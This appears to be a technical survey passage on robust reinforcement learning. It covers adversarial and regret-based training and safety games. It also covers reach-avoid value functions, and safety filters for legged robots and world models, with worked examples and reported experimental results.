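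Their theorem gives the required budget. If each step has a 2% chance of a gust, independently of the others, there are at most eight gusts with probability at least 99%. This bound depends on the gusts being independent. If 2% of walks instead take place in a storm with a gust at every step, and the rest are calm, each step still has a 2% chance of a gust, but 2% of walks exceed the budget, twice as many as the theorem allows. The fast gait earns nothing on those walks.

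Planning with a budget of deviations is easy if the adversary can decide as it goes and the learner sees each deviation. The planner adds the remaining budget to the state and works backwards, comparing at each step the outcome if the adversary waits with the outcome if it uses a deviation. If the adversary must instead pick the affected states in advance, the problem is NP-hard in general. It becomes tractable when only rewards are uncertain and the learner may randomise, but *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) shows that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one reward may deviate.

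### An adversary that keeps the task solvable

RRL-Stack, the method of Huang and colleagues, changes the adversary's aim instead of its options. With learner parameters θ and adversary parameters ψ, it solves

$$\max_{\theta}\,J(\theta,\psi)\quad\text{where}\quad \psi\in\arg\max_{\psi'}\big\{-\alpha\,J(\theta,\psi')+(1-\alpha)\,V^*(\psi')\big\}.$$

Here V\*(ψ′) is the highest return any policy could get against ψ′, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the adversary only minimizes the learner's return, which is the ordinary worst-case game. At α = 0.5 its objective is half the learner's regret. At α = 0 it picks the environment with the highest achievable return, regardless of the learner's return.

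In the example of the open and sealed environments, an adversary facing policy B scores 10(1 − α) in the open environment and 0 in the sealed one. For any α below 1, it therefore picks the open environment, where the learner can improve on B. Once the learner has mastered the open environment by switching to A, the adversary scores 10(1 − 2α) there. If α is above 0.5, this score is negative, so the adversary moves to the sealed environment.

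Although the adversary maximises regret at α = 0.5, the learner still maximises its return, so the result need not be the minimax-regret policy. Suppose policy C earns 90 in an easy environment, where the maximum is 100, and 5 in a hard one, where the maximum is 5. Policy D earns 100 in the easy environment and 0 in the hard one. The adversary picks the easy environment against C and the hard one against D, so the learner in RRL-Stack chooses C, which earns 90 rather than 0. The minimax-regret policy is D, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 10 for C.

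For any α below 1, RRL-Stack gives up the worst-case guarantee. At α = 0.4, policy A earns 10 against the adversary but 0 in the sealed environment, so 10 is not a lower bound.

V\* is unknown for a neural policy, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by training a third network, the oracle, to do as well as it can against the current adversary. In each iteration, the learner takes one step along the Stackelberg gradient, the adversary takes one step on its mixed objective, and the oracle trains until it stops improving. If the oracle is weak, the estimate of V\* is too low and a solvable environment can look impossible.

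For the highway-merging and lunar-lander tests, Huang and colleagues trained five policies per setting, each from a different random seed, and ran 48 episodes per policy. On the highway, a zero-sum adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the middle lane with its car, and the learner always drove into the end of the ramp. A policy trained without an adversary had not learned that the other car was dangerous. With α = 0.5, the learner moved into the middle lane and straight on to the far one, out of the other car's way. Its average reward was well above that of both alternatives over aggressiveness levels from 0 to 10 and varied less between runs.

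On the lunar lander, RRL-Stack did better than the alternatives mainly at command delays of 0 to 3 steps, and at more than 4 steps every method did badly. Huang and colleagues also varied α:

| α | Result on the lunar lander |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not robust |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | Robust |
| 0.6 and 1 | Too cautious |
| Adjusted automatically | About as good as 0.4 and 0.5 |

The change between α = 0.5 and 0.6 is consistent with the sign change in 1 − 2α. When the learner does as well as the oracle everywhere, the adversary's objective becomes (1 − 2α)V\*, so when α is above 0.5 the adversary favors environments where even the oracle does poorly. However, two small tasks with five runs each are weak evidence for a general rule.

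### Training on regret

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains on regret directly. An adversary builds an environment, and two policies, the learner and the antagonist, attempt it. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the learner's average return. The learner minimizes this regret, while the adversary and antagonist maximize it. An impossible environment gives the adversary no reward, because the antagonist fails there too. If faster solutions get higher returns, the adversary does best with the easiest environment that the learner can't yet solve, so the difficulty rises as the learner improves.

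When the returns for success and failure are far enough apart, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists. Suppose successes return between 90 and 100 and failures between 0 and 5. A policy that succeeds in every solvable environment never has a regret above 10. Any policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least 85 there, so minimax regret can't select it. Dennis and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the gap between the two ranges is larger than the spread within each. They also prove that the learner has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly best-respond, but gradient training may not reach one.

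Policies learned to find a goal among obstacles and were then tested on human-designed mazes, with ten trials for each of five seeds. PAIRED policies solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Policies trained against a worst-case adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and policies trained with random obstacles never solved the labyrinth. On the Hopper task, PAIRED policies also coped better with changes in mass and friction than policies trained against an unrestricted worst-case adversary.

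Maximising regret can also make learning stall. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) consider two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the learner but have the goal on opposite sides. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and missing it gives −1, so the learner can do no better than choose a side at random, which leaves a regret of 1 in each maze. The reward in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, where there is nothing left to learn, and the learner may never get good at ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues propose freezing the learner's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the T-mazes, then starting a new regret game on the remaining mazes. This keeps the original guarantee and can only improve the worst regret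 elsewhere, but repeating it until every environment has been covered is infeasible in large problems.

### Why regret is harder to compute

In an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP, robust value iteration efficiently finds the policy with the best worst-case performance. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the smallest possible worst-case regret is NP-hard even in this setting. Computing the regret of a single given policy is coNP-hard, so neither problem has an efficient general method under standard assumptions.

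Regret is difficult to handle because it compares two policies under the same transition kernel. The adversary tries to choose transition probabilities that lower the learner's return and raise the comparison policy's, but if both policies use the same uncertain transition, it can't choose different probabilities for each.

One of their examples has γ = 1/2 and a start state that leads to a side state with probability x and otherwise to a goal. One policy returns from the side state and tries again, which gives it a value of (1 − x)/(1 − x/4), while the other gives up and has a value of 1 − x. The policies do equally well at x = 0 and x = 1, so an adversary that checked only the extremes would find no regret. The largest difference, about 0.072, is at x = 4 − 2√3, or roughly 0.54. Checking the extremes is enough to find a single policy's worst-case return under rectangular sets of this kind.

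Engelen and colleagues suggest keeping several policies and choosing between them after deployment. Suppose a motor has an unknown slip p between 0 and 1, and a controller calibrated to c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². A single calibration at 1/2 has a worst-case regret of 1/4. With calibrations at 0, 1/2 and 1, the regret of the best one is at most 1/16. In a simulated data centre where returns can reach 2,080, the estimated regret fell from 14.3 with one policy to 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. These figures are for the case where the best policy to use is already known. With ten policies, only about half the runs had identified the best one after 10,000 trials, although the policies recommended by then were almost as good. The approach requires the environment to stay the same while the controller experiments.

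### Weighing disturbances by likelihood or risk

Other methods stay closer to the average return. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) mentions methods that average over only a chosen fraction of the permitted kernels. In the example of the two gaits, hard shoves make up 1% of conditions. Over the worst 5% of conditions, the fast gait averages 80 and the careful one averages 90. Over the worst 20%, the fast gait averages 95 and ranks first, so the ranking depends on the fraction the designer chooses.

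Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train on a collection of simulated models and give more weight to those in which the current policy does worse. Their method also uses a learned adversary subject to a divergence limit. They report better results than earlier robust methods on dynamics outside the training range.

RACER, a method by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, penalizes the adversary whenever the learner is in a risky state, for example when the walker's body is too low. On the walking task, an adversary that eased off in risky states led to higher and steadier returns than one that ignored risk, while one that attacked harder in those states made training worse. However, easing off gives the learner less practice at being pushed while it stumbles, which can happen in real use.

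### The price in ordinary performance

How much robust training reduces ordinary performance depends partly on the problem. The careful gait earns ten points less than the fast one in ordinary conditions, whatever algorithm is used. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* studies a setting where robustness and ordinary performance don't conflict. The adversary distorts observations, but never enough to change which action is best, so some policy is optimal both with and without attacks. Training against the strongest adversary still reduced the ordinary return by 32% to 72% on four simulated robots. The paper attributes this loss to stationary points where the learner gets stuck.

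Its remedy, BARPO, uses a weaker adversary, which picks the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities instead of the one that most lowers the return. The full method also trains partly on the ordinary return. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

| Robot | Standard training | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
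| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Policies trained against the weaker adversary held up better under attack, which supports the paper's explanation. Even without the training on ordinary return, their unattacked return was 75% to 156% higher than that of policies trained against the strongest adversary. Part of the drop in unattacked return that earlier experiments appeared to show from robust training may therefore have come from a failure of optimisation.

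A designer can also state the trade-off as a constraint. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the ordinary return at each update while requiring that the worst-case return does not fall.

### The case for keeping the worst case

Defenders of the worst-case criterion can reply that a relaxed criterion protects only if real disturbances stay within the limits it places on the adversary. RRL-Stack's adversary leaves a gap in traffic because making the merge impossible would produce no regret, but a driver who wants to keep the car out has no such reason to leave one.

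The reply is weak for that particular road, since the policy trained on the worst case also failed to merge. It is stronger where caution prevents serious losses. Suppose the robot breaks in Dennis and colleagues' example, so that the loss is 99 instead of 1. Of the two policies, minimax regret would still choose the risky one, whose largest regret is 99, over the one that always earns 0, whose largest regret is 100. Because minimax regret treats a missed gain of 100 as worse than a loss of 99, a designer who must not lose the robot should not use it.

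The worst-case bound also holds only under a condition, that the disturbance is in the permitted set. But a buyer can see from that set which disturbances the bound covers, whereas a setting such as α = 0.5 does not translate into a list of them. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, makes such assumptions easier to check. It records which change in conditions each method is claimed to handle, then tests the method on that change and on a set of changes common to all methods.

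## Safety games for robots

Safety games score each run by its worst moment rather than by a sum of rewards, in which enough reward before or after a fall can outweigh the fall. This matters when the designer must not lose the robot. The sign of the game's value shows whether the learner can avoid failure under every permitted disturbance.

### The smallest margin

Let g(x) be the safety margin of state x, which is negative if x counts as a failure. For a four-legged robot, it could be the height of the lowest corner of the torso minus 10 centimetres. The return is the smallest margin in the run,

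$$J=\min_{t}\,g(x_t).$$

Suppose one robot's margins over five steps are 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and another robot's margin is 0.2 at every step. The first robot has the higher sum, 1.3 compared with 1.0. But the new return uses the smallest margin, which is −0.1 for the first robot and 0.2 for the second, so the second robot ranks higher.

Let V(x) be the highest return the learner can guarantee from x. The smallest margin of a run is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next step on, and the players can influence only the latter. With u for the learner's action, d for the disturbance and f for the rule that produces the next state, this gives

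$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_u\min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

This is an Isaacs equation, in which the adversary sees the action before choosing the disturbance. Rufus Isaacs wrote about such games in continuous time at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. The learner can keep the robot safe forever if and only if the robot starts in a state x where V(x) is at least 0.

Take a system with one state variable,

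$$x'=1.5x+u+d,\qquad |u|\le1,\quad |d|\le0.5,$$

which fails when |x| exceeds 2, so that g(x) = 2 − |x|. Without disturbances, the learner can hold the state at 2, since 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2, and every state with |x| ≤ 2 is safe. With disturbances, the worst push cancels half of a full correction, and a state x near 1 moves to 1.5x − 0.5. This is no larger than x only if x is at most 1, so the safe states shrink to |x| ≤ 1.

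Once the state exceeds 1, the worst pushes increase the excess by half at every step. Starting from 1.1, they take the state through 1.15, 1.23, 1.34, 1.51 and 1.76 to 2.14, and it fails on the sixth step. The margin at the start was 0.9, so the current margin alone is not enough to predict the failure.

### Reaching a safe place

A robot can also secure its future by reaching a place where it knows how to stay safe. Let ℓ(x) be a second margin, which is at least 0 inside a target set. In a reach-avoid game, the return is

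$$\max_{t}\;\min\Big\{\ell(x_t),\;\min_{s\le t}g(x_s)\Big\},$$

which is at least 0 only if the robot reaches the target without failing first. The Isaacs equation becomes

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max\big\{\ell(x),\;\max_u\min_d V(f(x,u,d))\big\}\Big\}.$$

At each step the learner can count the run as finished or play on, and the present safety margin limits the return either way.

In the example, |x| ≤ 0.5 is a suitable target. From there the learner can play u = −1.5x, so the next state equals the adversary's push, which is at most 0.5 in size. From 0.9, the learner can reach the target within four steps, however the adversary pushes. From exactly 1, the adversary can hold the state at 1 forever, so the robot stays safe but never reaches the target.

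In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) chose a stable stance as the target for a four-legged robot. The choice mattered because controllers they had trained only to avoid failure overreacted and flipped the real robot over before anyone pulled on it.

### A discount for learning

The first Isaacs equation can have several solutions. In the example, suppose the designer cuts off the margin at −1, so that no state scores lower. Then V = −1 everywhere also satisfies the equation, and value iteration that starts from this guess never leaves it. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, therefore use a discounted version,

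$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_u\min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

Like the robust Bellman equation, this one has a unique solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess. The solution approaches the true value as γ approaches 1.

For γ below 1, the discounted value can only overestimate safety, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the true value. In the example with γ = 0.9, the state 1.05 gets a value of about +0.03, although the worst pushes lead to failure on the eighth step. With γ = 0.99, even 1.000001 correctly gets a negative value. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, argue that some earlier discounted equations changed the meaning of the original problem in this way. They propose an operator that preserves it, and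 in their numerical tests the boundary between safe and unsafe states matched the undiscounted solution.

### Why grids stop at five or six dimensions

The classic way to solve an Isaacs equation is to store V on a grid of states. Hsu and colleagues did this for a small simulated car with five state variables: two for position, and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. The grid had about 91 million cells, or roughly 39 values per variable, and took up 0.7 gigabytes. At the same resolution, a sixth variable would raise the memory needed to 27 gigabytes, and the 36 variables of a four-legged robot would need about 10⁵⁷ cells.

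ISAACS replaces the grid with three neural networks. A controller chooses actions, a disturbance network chooses pushes, and a critic estimates the value of each combination of state, action and push. In each training episode, the controller plays against a disturbance network drawn from a leaderboard of past ones, and the program stores every transition. It then adjusts the critic towards the right-hand side of the discounted equation. It updates the disturbance network to lower the critic's estimate and the controller to raise it, with several disturbance updates for each controller update. Periodically, the saved controllers and disturbances play a tournament, and the program removes the weakest from the leaderboard. Like Vinitsky and colleagues' populations of adversaries, the leaderboard keeps the controller from adapting to a single opponent.

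The car's state space is small enough to solve the game on a grid, so Hsu and colleagues could measure how far the networks were from the solution. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%, so most of its errors were cautious. Against the grid's worst-case disturbance, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states that the grid's controller could keep safe. The learned disturbance was weaker than the true worst case, and the learned controller survived simulated games against it from 12% of the states where that controller could fail. Controllers trained with random disturbances lost safety much faster, as the permitted disturbance grew, than those trained against a learned disturbance.

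### Filters that override unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between the robot's motors and a task policy that may not account for safety. At each step, it either passes on the policy's proposed action or replaces it with a safer one, usually from a fallback controller. Designers can then change the robot's task without repeating the safety training.

Hsu and colleagues tested three filters on the simulated car. They picked 395 starting states from which the task policy alone would fail but the learned controller would not, and applied the grid's disturbance.

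| The filter passes an action if | Runs without failure | Proof of safety |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's value is positive | 94% | None |
| The car survives a simulated game against the learned disturbance | 99% | None |
| The car avoids failure under every permitted disturbance | 100% | Yes, for the length of the look-ahead |

The third filter first simulates the car taking the proposed action and then following the learned controller, with no disturbance. It then computes a linear controller that steers the car back towards this path, and a tube around the path that contains every position the permitted disturbances could produce. The action passes only if the tube avoids all failures and the corrections stay within the motors' limits. If a check over H steps succeeds, the car is safe for at least H + 1 steps, and every later success renews the guarantee. For the guarantee to last indefinitely,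 the tube must end in a set where the car can stay safe, such as the target of a reach-avoid game.

The proof holds however badly the networks perform, since a poor controller only makes the filter reject more actions. It requires correct limits on the disturbances and on the error of the linear approximation. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues allowed for that error by enlarging the disturbance limit by 5%, so the theorem alone does not guarantee the 100% safety rate they observed with a look-ahead of 50 steps (five seconds). A critic filter with a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0 also had no failures, but a designer can find such a threshold only by testing.

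### Tugging on real robots

Nguyen and colleagues think filters that guard against every possible disturbance are too restrictive for legged robots. Their gameplay filter simulates a single game with all 36 state variables while the robot walks. In the simulation, the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the learned fallback controller against the learned disturbance. The action passes if the simulated robot reaches its stable stance without falling.

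The learned disturbance may not be the worst one, as in the car example, so this filter has no proof of safety. Requiring the robot to reach the stance within the look-ahead makes the filter more cautious when the look-ahead is short. In simulation, this filter had no falls at any look-ahead length tested, while a version that only checked for falls did worse than no filter at short lengths.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the networks in simulation with forces of up to 50 newtons. People then pulled on a real robot, the Ghost Robotics S40, as it walked, and sent it over rough ground not included in training.

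| Filter | Tugging: runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Rough ground: runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Critic | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| None | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

Among failed runs, the lowest peak force was 52.7 newtons with the gameplay filter, just above the training limit, but only 40 newtons with the critic filter. Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody can repeat a tug exactly, so these comparisons are approximate. On rough ground, successful runs took about two and a half times as long with the gameplay filter as without a filter.

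The gameplay filter kept a second robot, the Unitree Go2, from falling in eight of ten runs, and the manufacturer's walking controller did so in seven. With either method, the robot never fell in the five runs where forces stayed within the 50-newton limit. A difference of one run in ten is no evidence that the filter is better than a well-engineered controller.

In another test on the S40, the learned safety controller withstood at least 100 newtons from each of four directions. A controller trained with random disturbances withstood between 43 and 72 newtons. The robot withstood at least 140 newtons when it held a fixed pose, so the harder part of the fallback controller's job is getting a moving robot into that pose.

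A safety filter need not lower a robot's performance in the long run. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider a perfect filter, which overrides an action only if it could take the robot out of the largest safe set. They prove that a task policy that is optimal when trained with this filter as part of the environment achieves as high a return as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter is used afterward. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists. A learned critic with a false-unsafe rate of 20.4% is far from perfect, and it may wrongly block the best actions.

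### MAGICS as a game with three players

ISAACS has no proof that its training converges. Wang and colleagues designed MAGICS to provide one, treating the critic as a third player. The critic, with parameters ω, minimises its prediction error L. The controller, with parameters θ, maximises the critic's estimate of the return, and the disturbance, with parameters ψ, minimises that estimate. The game between the controller and the disturbance is zero-sum, but the full game is general-sum because the critic's objective is accuracy rather than a high or low return.

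The critic leads. Its error depends on the two policies it evaluates, and both policies change in response to the critic. The total derivative of its error is

$$\frac{dL}{d\omega}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\omega}+\frac{d\theta}{d\omega}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi}{d\omega}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\psi}.$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term of the gradient. MAGICS adds the other two terms, which make it a Stackelberg gradient, and gives the disturbance a higher learning rate than the controller.

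The theorem covers training that starts close enough to a strict local Stackelberg point of the three-player game. If the ratio of the disturbance's learning rate to the controller's exceeds some finite threshold, and the critic's steps shrink faster than the controller's, all three networks converge to that point with probability 1. Like the local results for GDA, the theorem doesn't specify how close the start must be. It also doesn't guarantee safety against very different disturbances.

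Wang and colleagues tested two versions of MAGICS, based on the standard algorithms A2C, which learns from new runs of the current policies, and SAC, which also reuses stored transitions. The controller had to swing up a pendulum and keep it upright in one task, and make the simulated runner HalfCheetah run while the disturbance twisted its paws in the other. They compared MAGICS with a variant that kept the disturbance's higher learning rate but dropped the Stackelberg gradient, and with ordinary training at equal learning rates. They tested each controller against the disturbances from all three methods. The table gives each controller's lowest average result, as a share of games won on the pendulum and as a return on HalfCheetah.

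| Task and algorithm | MAGICS | Faster disturbance only | Equal learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C | 67.4% | 36.4% | 53.0% |
| Pendulum, SAC | 63.3% | 51.5% | 60.3% |
| HalfCheetah, A2C | 968 | 285 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 1,444 | 1,207 | 990 |

On the pendulum, MAGICS beat equal learning rates by 14 percentage points with A2C but by only 3 with SAC. Against the disturbance from ordinary SAC training, all three SAC controllers won between 80% and 83% of games, and MAGICS was not the best. The gains on HalfCheetah were larger with both algorithms. A faster-learning disturbance without the Stackelberg gradient did worse than equal learning rates in three of the four comparisons, so the higher learning-rate ratio that the theory requires didn't help by itself.

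Wang and colleagues also suggest that MAGICS produces stronger attackers. The pendulum results with A2C provide little support for this, because the controller from ordinary training won 59.6% of games against the MAGICS disturbance and 53.0% against the disturbance from its own training. None of these games used a new adversary trained against the finished controller.

The extra terms contain second derivatives, so a gradient step takes about 5.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one with A2C, and about 10.5 times as much with SAC. Approximating the matrix of second derivatives with first derivatives reduces the SAC figure to about 1.8. Wang and colleagues used this approximation in their SAC version, but the theorem assumes the true Stackelberg gradient, apart from zero-mean noise.

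Wang and colleagues also trained one Go2 controller with MAGICS and another with ISAACS, both in simulation with forces of up to 50 newtons, and put each into a critic filter. The MAGICS robot stayed up for the whole 25-second test while a person pulled on it with a peak force above 120 newtons. The ISAACS robot fell under a weaker peak force. They report no number of trials, and the person did not pull in the same way each time, so the test shows that MAGICS can work on hardware but does not measure its advantage over ISAACS.

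### Smoother corrections with barrier functions

Filters that switch to a fallback controller at the last moment can make a robot jerk back and forth between two policies. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is at least 0 on a set of safe states, and the learner can always keep it from falling too fast. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove that the value V from the Isaacs equation is such a function for the largest safe set. Their filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies a condition such as

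$$\min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\;\ge\;0.9\,V(x),$$

so that even the worst disturbance can take away at most 10% of the value in one step.

In the example with one state variable, V(0.8) = 1.2. If the task policy proposes u = 0 at this state, the worst push would take the state to 1.7, outside the safe set, so a switching filter might apply the full correction of −1. The barrier filter applies −0.78, which limits the next state to 0.92 and the loss of value to 10%.

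With the exact V, the robot stays in the largest safe set forever, and the filter always has a permitted action. The neural version replaces V with a learned critic and the minimum over d with a disturbance network that takes both the state and the action as input. Oh and colleagues train this network against many saved controllers, because a network trained against only one may respond poorly to the filter's other actions. If its disturbances are locally the worst, the condition also holds for nearby disturbance policies. This guarantee is much weaker than the exact theorem and assumes the critic's values are correct.

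On a simulated Go2 under forces of up to 50 newtons, the barrier filter prevented falls in all 50 trials, compared with 38% of trials for a switching filter and 16% with no filter. Zero falls in 50 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The test also favoured the barrier filter because the pushes came from the same disturbance network that the filter uses to predict the worst push. Oh and colleagues did not test the filter on a real robot.

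### Disturbances inside a learned world model

All these methods need a state with a physical meaning and a list of permitted forces. A robot that works from camera images may have neither. It can instead use a world model, a network that compresses images into an internal state and predicts the next internal state for each action. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may serve the egg or flip it, depending on the egg's mass and the amount of oil on the spatula, neither of which the model represents explicitly.

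Seo and Bajcsy's adversary changes the model's prediction. It may choose any distribution over next internal states within a limited KL divergence of the predicted one, but it may not use internal states that look unlike the training data. Without the second rule, it could make safe actions look dangerous by choosing impossible outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy illustrate this with a simulated car whose steering command randomly changes sign. Turning right to pass an obstacle is risky because the car may turn left into it. Driving straight on a path that misses the obstacle is safe because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing, but without the second rule, the adversary could still make the model predict a crash.

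Seo and Bajcsy choose the size of the uncertainty set by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find a threshold that covers new cases at a chosen rate. That coverage assumes that the new transitions resemble the held-out ones, so it may not hold in a kitchen with a different spatula. In experiments with a real Franka robot arm, a safety filter trained against this adversary reduced failures from 44% to 13%. A second method used the same adversary to choose among actions proposed by an existing policy, and raised that policy's success rate from 35% to 70%.
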